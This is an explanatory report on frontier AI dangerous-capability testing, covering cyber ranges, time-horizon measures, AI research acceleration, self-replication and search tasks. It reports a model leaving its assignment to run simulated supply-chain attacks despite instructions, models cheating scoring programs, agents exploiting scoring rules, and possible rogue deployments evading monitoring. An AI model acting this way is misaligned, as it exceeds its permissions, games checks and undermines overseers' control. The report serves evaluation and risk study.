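| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |

Much of Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts in which it completed the full attack. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 in total, and the three full attacks account for 96 of those steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

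Step counts are still useful for comparing models that never finish the attack. But they give every step the same weight, even though one step may take an expert a few minutes and another several hours.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and failed to complete the range, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

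### How little ten attempts establish

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. The lower end is the rate at which a model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
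|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The range of possible success rates is wide enough to matter for risk. Over five independent attempts, a model with a 7% success rate has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a 65% success rate is almost certain to. A real attacker may not get five attempts, though, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

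The increase from three to six successes is also weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times in twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while AISI's later post reports three, but this difference hardly changes the conclusion.

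### How long a task can models complete?

AISI has too few ranges to measure a trend, so it uses a larger collection of self-contained cyber tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of these and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. AISI then uses a model's success rates across the tasks to estimate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was a task that would take an expert 16 minutes. METR applies the same idea to software tasks.

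In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The trend before these two models does not depend on any single result. Leaving out one model at a time changes the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An independent study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate instead of 80%, so the two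 estimates are only roughly comparable.

The newest estimates are much less certain because the tasks have become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after AISI removed its token limit. If a model solves nearly every task, nobody can tell at what task length its success rate would fall to 80%.

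AISI deliberately lowers the scores with that limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, because without it the best models would do too well for AISI to calculate a length. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging the longest task a well-funded attacker could complete. Newer models also benefit more from extra tokens, so the limit may hide some of the progress.

### Zero Energy

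AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for the hardest, Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design.

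Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity. The agent gets no login details and has to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows computers.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route through its network, so a model cannot succeed there just by finding weaknesses a designer left for it. There is also no intended sequence of steps to count, so the main result is whether the model reaches the goal.

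| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports the numbers of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. The sample is again small, but the interval is high enough to show that the model's success was clearly not a fluke.

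The result surprised AISI, which had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

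The test was easier than AISI had intended because a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The results therefore show what the models can do after an attacker has gained a foothold, but provide little evidence of whether they could gain one. If Sol had the same head start, the mistake probably does not explain why it failed and both Astra models succeeded. AISI plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network in the next version.

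AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for other companies' models. For models released since September 2026, the result therefore supports a conclusion about OpenAI's two Astra models but can't be used to rank them against Anthropic's or Google's.

### Defenders, alarms and untidy networks

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no security team watches the network and no person or AI system responds to the attack. In a real company, someone might disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password during the attack.

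Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long operation. Suppose each of 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack. A model that always completed the undefended range would succeed 19% of the time (0.95^32), or 52% of the time if the chance per step were 2%. Speed also matters, because a team that takes two days to investigate an alarm would be too late to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run.

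The Last Ones had no defenders, so the agents had no reason to avoid detection, and their behaviour there may not show how well they could hide. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than Sol at long operations but barely better at evasion. Results from a range without defenders may therefore overstate the practical importance of Astra's progress.

Nobody can yet say how much a competent human security team would change AISI's results. The automated protection in Zero Energy did not stop either Astra model, so some common defences are not enough. Early experiments pitting AI attackers against AI defenders suggest that defenders do not guarantee safety and that the outcome can depend heavily on the network. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would be a more direct test.

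Zero Energy is also tidier than most real networks. It has no real users, no cloud services for managing logins and no accumulated old systems. A messier network could slow an attacker down, but it can also offer an easy way in through a forgotten server or a careless employee. Some of the range's defences were also weaker than they could have been. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

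Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The simulation's lack of defenders is little reassurance for organisations with weak security and nobody watching their networks.

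AISI's results may also understate what an attacker could achieve. The models worked alone, and AISI says a larger budget, a better harness or guidance from a person could improve their performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. On the other hand, AISI had disabled the safeguards that an ordinary user would face.

### Attacks outside the agreed scope

The agents in these ranges attacked because the testers told them to. AISI has also tested whether a model will attack systems outside its assignment, which measures inclination more than ability.

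AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In some runs, Astra left the assigned target and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It used false identities and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects. No real project was at risk, because other language models simulated everything outside Astra.

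OpenAI reports that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet. This figure counts individual runs rather than distinct challenges. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to two in 500 (0.4%).

The other figure, 29.2%, comes from AISI's later report. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes it as the share of runs in which Astra completed a supply-chain attack. The share was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

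The two figures should not be read as a rise from 12% to 29%. A looser definition probably does not explain the higher second figure, since completing an attack is, if anything, a stricter criterion. AISI may have used different scenarios or selected the runs differently, but this cannot be determined from the published figures. The number of runs behind the percentages is also unclear. They would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs, for example, but also many larger samples.

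Clear instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30 in OpenAI's figures, to 0.4% of runs. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. But when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main uncertainty is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. It often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in its surroundings. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. However, models from other companies have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting against real systems, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does not make its actions safe.

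## Long autonomous tasks, AI research and self-replication

GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked without guidance for about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network. Testers treat this ability to work alone for a long time as a risk in itself.

Someone who wants to cause harm usually needs skill, or skilled helpers, to plan the work, notice mistakes and decide what to do next. An AI agent that can do this could replace those helpers, or pursue a harmful goal that nobody gave it. It could also speed up AI development, which consists largely of long software projects and experiments. More dangerous models might then arrive before developers and governments are prepared for them.

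Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, count autonomy among the capabilities that could let an AI system escape human control. They score each model on capability, misaligned motives and evasion of monitoring, then multiply the three scores, so a model needs all three to rate as a high risk. Across 13 models, the combined score correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with how often a model completed a harmful objective undetected in simulations. The researchers built the simulations around the same traits that the score measures, which makes the correlation weaker evidence for the score. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed the simulations more often, so the ability to do long tasks is only part of this risk.

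### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. METR times people with relevant experience on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks to find the model's success rate at each length. METR fits the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two is the same step as going from four hours to eight.

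If h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, the predicted success rate on a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

where b is the slope, or how quickly the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so b is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the formula predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete about 43% of such tasks.

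Opus 4.5's predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, dropping only seven points between 289 minutes and eight hours. By the same formula, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. The far ends of the curve are unreliable, since a single badly written task can keep a model below 99%. Still, the roughly tenfold gap between the two published horizons is typical of recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes.

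The 50% horizon is a suitable measure for threats where an agent can try again after failing. An agent that must avoid any visible mistake needs a much higher success rate, and its horizon at that rate will be much shorter.

A time horizon measures how long a person would need to do a task, though people often misread it as how long a model can run. A model may finish the same task much faster or spend days on it. The test tasks have clear goals and results that a program can usually check. Most office work has neither, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model could do half of a typical employee's long assignments.

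AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar trend on AISI's own software tasks. In late 2023, the best models completed less than 5% of the tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed more than 40%. Part of such a gain can come from the harness instead of the model. On a public programming test in late 2024, the best outside harness raised the success rate by almost 40% compared with a basic one.

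METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It suspected that growth had been faster since 2024, but had only six data points to support this. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, the estimated rate rose to about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the update.

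### When the model cheats

The measure failed to give a consistent estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. An agent cheats when it gets the scoring program to accept its result without doing the task as intended.

The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which equals almost 17 months of progress at tenfold growth a year. The treatment of cheating therefore changed the figure more than a typical new model does.

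The shallow slope is part of the reason. With Opus 4.5's slope, raising a model's success rate at a given task length from 50% to 73% would increase its horizon more than fivefold. With the same slope, Sol's horizon would grow from 11 to 270 hours if its success rate on 11-hour tasks rose from 50% to about 87%. A moderate number of disputed attempts can therefore change the horizon greatly, especially when the test has few tasks long enough to show where the model begins to fail.

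None of the three figures is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for the wrong skill. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating could also distort the result if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. METR did not consider the estimates robust. Frequent cheating is a useful finding for someone worried about unsupervised agents, but it is evidence of what the model is inclined to do and only weak evidence of how long a task it can complete.

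METR's later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied on other evidence. thezvi quotes its finding that the model solved "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also nearly saturated a long task of which earlier models had solved between half and three-quarters. These results suggest a large improvement, but they can't be converted into a one-month time horizon, which would require success rates and human completion times for many tasks of different lengths. thezvi thinks METR had run few tests of its own and was relying partly on near-anecdotal evidence.

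### Tests of research skill

The narrowest tests of AI research give an agent a working program that trains a small model. The agent has to make the program faster without making the trained model worse. A computer can time both versions, so the measurement is objective, but the speedup depends on how inefficient the original was. Making careless code fifty times faster may take less skill than getting a 10% speedup from a program that specialists have already tuned.

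In other tests, the agent has to reproduce a published paper by writing the code, running the experiments and comparing the results. This takes longer and involves more kinds of work, and graders can use a rubric to give credit for the parts that succeed. However, the agent doesn't have to choose which idea to try, often a researcher's hardest decision, because the paper already describes the idea that worked.

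In an open-ended project, the agent has to make that decision too. It gets a research question, and researchers judge the finished work much as they would judge a colleague's. Unpublished questions are best because the agent cannot have seen the answers, and researchers who have worked on them know what a good answer looks like. But each project takes a lot of expert time, so a test can include only a few, and the judges may disagree about how good the work is.

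A model could do very well on the first two kinds of test and still contribute little on the third. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, though METR was not certain.

Some tests labelled "AI R&D" measure how safely agents behave rather than how well they do research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines whether agents become less safe as they build up their own memories and tools. It found that agents continued to exploit scoring rules and reuse unsafe tools at non-negligible rates, and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. A poor result on such a test is a reason to supervise an agent more closely, but it does not show that the agent is good at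 research.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Research tests cannot show how much AI speeds up a whole company, so evaluators also use the company's own records. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

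Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argued from the figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presented the argument as his own opinion, noted that others at METR disagreed, and said that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

Staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because the company counted a missing answer as a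 negative one.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could also produce a much smaller speedup for the company. Suppose people's work takes up half of the time between an idea and a result, and waiting for experiments takes up the other half. If people work 12 times as fast but experiments take as long as before, the whole cycle becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. These proportions are invented, but they show why one cannot infer a company's rate of progress from its employees' productivity alone.

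In spring 2026, the available evidence still suggested that AI was having a modest effect on the pace of AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

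Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's broader conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

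Several other numbers appeared in the debate, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| What the figure measures | Multiple | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | thezvi, quoting METR |
| Growth in the index when METR includes all developers' models | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| Acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 | Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) |
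| Rate of progress cited in the debate over Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62–2.28) | thezvi |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity | About 12 | The Indian Express |

METR suggests two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the data were analysed.

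These estimates also depend on where the analyst places the change in the trend. When Anthropic fitted its own index after Mythos Preview in April, placing the change at Opus 4.5 gave growth 1.86 times the earlier rate, while placing it at Opus 4.6 gave 4.28 times. The unreleased models that METR could see make the trend easier to judge. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that growth then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models fit a lasting change in the rate better, and Anthropic accepted this interpretation in the Mythos 5.2 system card.

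METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with 1.9 times for all causes together. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research, and that fully autonomous contributions were still less important.

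METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because AECI mostly covers tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen recently and AECI has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. The team did not fully agree, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

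Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

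This is a reasonable argument for hiding technical methods from competitors, but a weaker one against letting anyone outside the two organisations check the conclusion, since a government body could review the evidence without publishing it.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

The estimate matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for most of it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly under two, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

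In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

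A few days after METR's reports, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that using the model internally "does not accelerate our aggregate AI R&D progress by a factor of 2". Anthropic's statement and METR's concern different models and different quantities, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's capabilities were improving overall, while Anthropic's statement was about the effect of using Mythos 5.2. METR's data included Model 4, an unreleased system that finished training in September or October. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3, and METR had tested a version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one. Since Model 4 might be more useful for research, Anthropic could be improving at twice its old rate even if Mythos 5.2 alone would not have doubled that rate.

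thezvi does not think this rescues Anthropic's judgement. The two models have fairly similar abilities, and the estimate of 1.88 is too close to two to exclude a doubling. In 32 of 100 repeated fits, the result was two or more. If those fits are a fair guide to the uncertainty, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the rate had already doubled. He argues that Anthropic should treat a threshold as reached when it cannot rule this out.

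The company's policy gives another reason to do so, because it applies when Anthropic "observes or expects" the required acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was her personal view; she works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

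Anthropic soon reached a similar practical conclusion. In an early November version of its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, it updated the filing to say that it had met the threshold. thezvi quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

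Both sides now accept that the threshold applies, but they still disagree about whether the models of mid-November had already caused a doubling. The public evidence cannot settle this. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with either answer, and the threshold also refers to the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, which may have been faster than METR's baseline. Anthropic made the safer choice by acting on what it expected, because benchmark trends become clear only after several models have appeared, and by then the acceleration would have been under way for months.

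### Can a model copy itself?

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to shut down. To do so, it would need its weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), enough computing power to run them, and a way to install the copy and keep it running. Testers cannot safely let a dangerous model try all this on the open internet, so they usually test each part separately in simplified environments.

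AISI's RepliBench covers these four stages. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI reports results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

A model that averages 60% across the four stages could succeed at copying itself much less than 60% of the time. If success at each stage were independent, a model with a 60% chance at each would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). The models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing a copy and keeping it running. A model that completed the first two stages every time and the last two 20% of the time would also average 60%, but would complete all four only 4% of the time.

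AISI thought the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. It had seen no model try to replicate itself spontaneously. Its results cover only models released by October 2025. Later models are much better at long operations across networks, which probably helps with the stages where earlier models were weak, so the 60% figure is likely out of date.

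Shanghai AI Laboratory tests a more complete sequence of steps. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself onto other machines without human supervision. Their February 2026 report added a scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination. They selected 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several that anyone can download.

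Testing the whole sequence avoids having to guess how the parts combine. The threat of termination makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that does nothing may be unable to copy itself or may simply not try. Testers therefore also need runs in which they tell the model to make a copy.

Successful self-replication also means something different for a downloadable model, because the agent does not have to steal its own weights. For a company's private model, that may be the best-protected step in the process. Models in the Shanghai study range from 27 billion parameters to about a trillion. At one byte per parameter, a copy of the smallest takes up about 27 gigabytes and fits on a single powerful graphics card, while the largest needs about a terabyte of memory spread over many cards. Smaller models are therefore easier to copy, but they are usually less capable. A copy of a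 public model gives people nothing they could not already download, although one that keeps itself running without an owner would be harder to stop.

A model inside an AI company may not need to copy itself elsewhere, since the weights and the computers are already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this possibility with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust in the following months.

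## Search, database and biological software tasks

Without tools, a language model has only what it learned in training and what the user tells it. Search gives it newer papers, obscure details and records in specialist databases, while biological software lets it analyse and design DNA and proteins. Evaluators test these skills mostly because of biological risk, since much of the preparation for a laboratory experiment takes place on a computer.

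### What search adds

Anyone who might misuse a model can already use a search engine, so the ability to look things up adds little risk by itself. The concern is that a model may search much better than the person asking. It may use specialist terms, read hundreds of pages quickly, and connect a detail in one paper with a problem described in another.

Search helps most when a task needs several facts at once. Suppose an answer depends on five independent facts, and a model remembers each with a probability of 0.7. It will remember all five about 17% of the time (0.7^5). If search finds half of the facts the model is missing, the probability of having each fact rises to 0.85, and the probability of having all five rises to about 44%. A test that asks for one fact at a time would show a gain of 15 percentage points, but the gain on the complete answer is almost twice as large.

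Search can also undo unlearning, a safeguard that removes knowledge from a model but not from the web. The model may be able to look up a published fact that was removed, provided it still has enough background knowledge to identify the answer.

Specialist databases are harder to search than the web. They can hold millions of records, some incomplete or badly labelled, and a slightly wrong set of records looks much like the right one.

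### Browsing and literature tests

BrowseComp, an OpenAI test, measures general browsing skill. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers start from an obscure fact and describe it indirectly, so a model has to follow several clues across websites. The questions contain nothing dangerous, and a high score mainly shows that a model searches persistently.

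BrowseComp hardly tests whether a model can decide which sources to trust or what to do when two papers disagree. Someone planning serious harm would have to do both, since their questions would seldom have one short answer.

LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's collection of biology tests, is closer to scientific work. Its literature questions concern findings in the body of a paper but not its abstract, and some require the supplementary files. Its database questions require looking up facts about genes, diseases or proteins in specialist databases. All of this is ordinary work for a biology student, so these tests also measure general usefulness.

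Public tests are less reliable when the model can browse, because the questions and answers may be online, along with papers or forum posts that discuss them. If a model could answer half of the questions without leaked answers and found leaked answers to a fifth of the rest, its score would rise from 50% to 60%. A tester who compared the model with and without search would then credit search with ten points that came from the leak.

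Testers can block known copies of the test, read the model's search history, write questions about unpublished results, or keep a version of the test private. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* mentions that OpenAI used an internal version of BrowseComp for the GPT-6.2 model in ChatGPT. Private questions prevent the simplest kind of leak, but outsiders cannot check whether they are good questions.

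### GPT-6 Astra with and without search

Few published dangerous-capability tests compare the same model with and without search, and one of those comparisons exists because OpenAI made a mistake. OpenAI originally reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on SecureBio's World Class Biology test. It lowered the score to 59.2% on 30 October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Astra had used web search for the original score, but the models it was compared with had not.

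After the correction, Astra trails GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 67.6%, by 8.4 points instead of 6. The correction also suggests that search raised Astra's score by only 2.4 points, or about two of the 96 questions. If Astra's scores vary as little between runs as GPT-5.5's, chance variation probably does not explain this gain, but a different set of questions could easily produce a larger or smaller one.

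Search could add more to biological risk than the World Class Biology results indicate. Much of the specialist knowledge its questions test may not be on the web in a form that a model can find, and the questions supply context that a beginner would have to search for. Search might help far more with a long project, where the model needs many pieces of information and can check its plans against published work.

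The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with the other models, but the higher one may be more relevant for estimating what a user could get, because the models people use often have search. Ideally, developers would publish both, but since the incidents of 2026 they have had a strong reason to limit internet access during tests.

### Searches for people

Someone can also use search to find a person by combining details that are harmless on their own. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a country's 60 million people live in a certain town, which leaves 60,000. If 1 in 500 people have a certain occupation, about 120 remain. Knowing the year of birth might narrow this to one or two. These numbers are invented, and the arithmetic holds only if the details are independent, but three ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone.

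An agent could gather such details from public records, old news stories and social media, and combine them in minutes. The likely harms are stalking, harassment, identity theft and fraud. Like the harms from locating photographs, these fall well short of a catastrophe. But automation would let one person target thousands of people, so the total harm could be large.

The same skill can be a step in a more serious attack, for example by identifying whom to deceive at a power company. Whether it then counts as a dangerous capability depends on how much of an obstacle the research was. The skill adds little for an attacker who can already find the company's staff on a networking site, but it may help a lot in writing convincing messages to 5,000 employees.

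A fair test would use volunteers or invented people with planted web pages. It would count false details as well as correct ones, because a wrong match could expose a bystander with the same name. It would compare the model's results with those of a person who had a search engine and the same amount of time. Testing the safeguards is harder, since a stalker and someone looking for an old friend may make exactly the same request.

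### Retrieving the right records

Small mistakes an agent makes when collecting data can ruin all the work it does afterwards. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes VirBench, which tests how accurately agents collect data. It has 120 requests for the genetic sequences of 40 pathogens, like those a virologist might make when tracking an outbreak or designing a diagnostic test. The agents had to find the records in NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use every day, and the researchers had worked out the correct number of records for each request by hand.

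The six systems included Claude, GPT and two agents specialised for biology. Their mean accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, and newer general models did much better than older ones. The same model often gave different answers to the same request. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 three times for a set of Ebola records from the West African epidemic, it returned 106, 15 and 5. The correct number was 266.

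To see how much this mattered, the researchers used each set to estimate when the outbreak began. The correct records gave January 2014. One of the incomplete sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. Another gave April 2014, which is wrong but plausible. An expert might notice that this set had no records from Guinea, but a beginner probably would not.

The agents failed mainly by stopping before they had retrieved all of a large set of records, or by applying the filters wrongly and keeping records that did not belong. Their performance fell when a request combined more than three or four conditions. Luebbert mostly blames the database, because much of its filtering works only through a web page designed for people. This is plausible, but the model matters too, since scores varied widely among systems using the same database.

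The researchers then gave the agents a tool called gget virus, which runs the search in a fixed way and records what it did. Every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%. The gap between the best and worst agents shrank from about 74 percentage points to less than 10.

Even the best model's gain would make a large difference over a series of retrievals. If accuracy were the chance of getting one retrieval right, raising it from 91.3% to 99.7% would raise an agent's chance of getting ten in a row right from about 40% to 97%.

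A score therefore measures a model together with its tools. Someone who tested the weakest agent without gget virus, a free program, would have wrongly concluded that it could not do this work. This is a problem for companies that decide on safeguards before release, because other people can build better tools for a model afterwards. Limiting access to the best models also gives less protection when a good tool does the difficult part.

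A model with web access may find the tool on its own. In one of its 360 runs, GPT-5.5 discovered gget virus and used it unprompted. Of its three attempts at that request, only this one produced the right answer. The researchers had meant to test the model without the tool, so the run did not measure quite what they intended.
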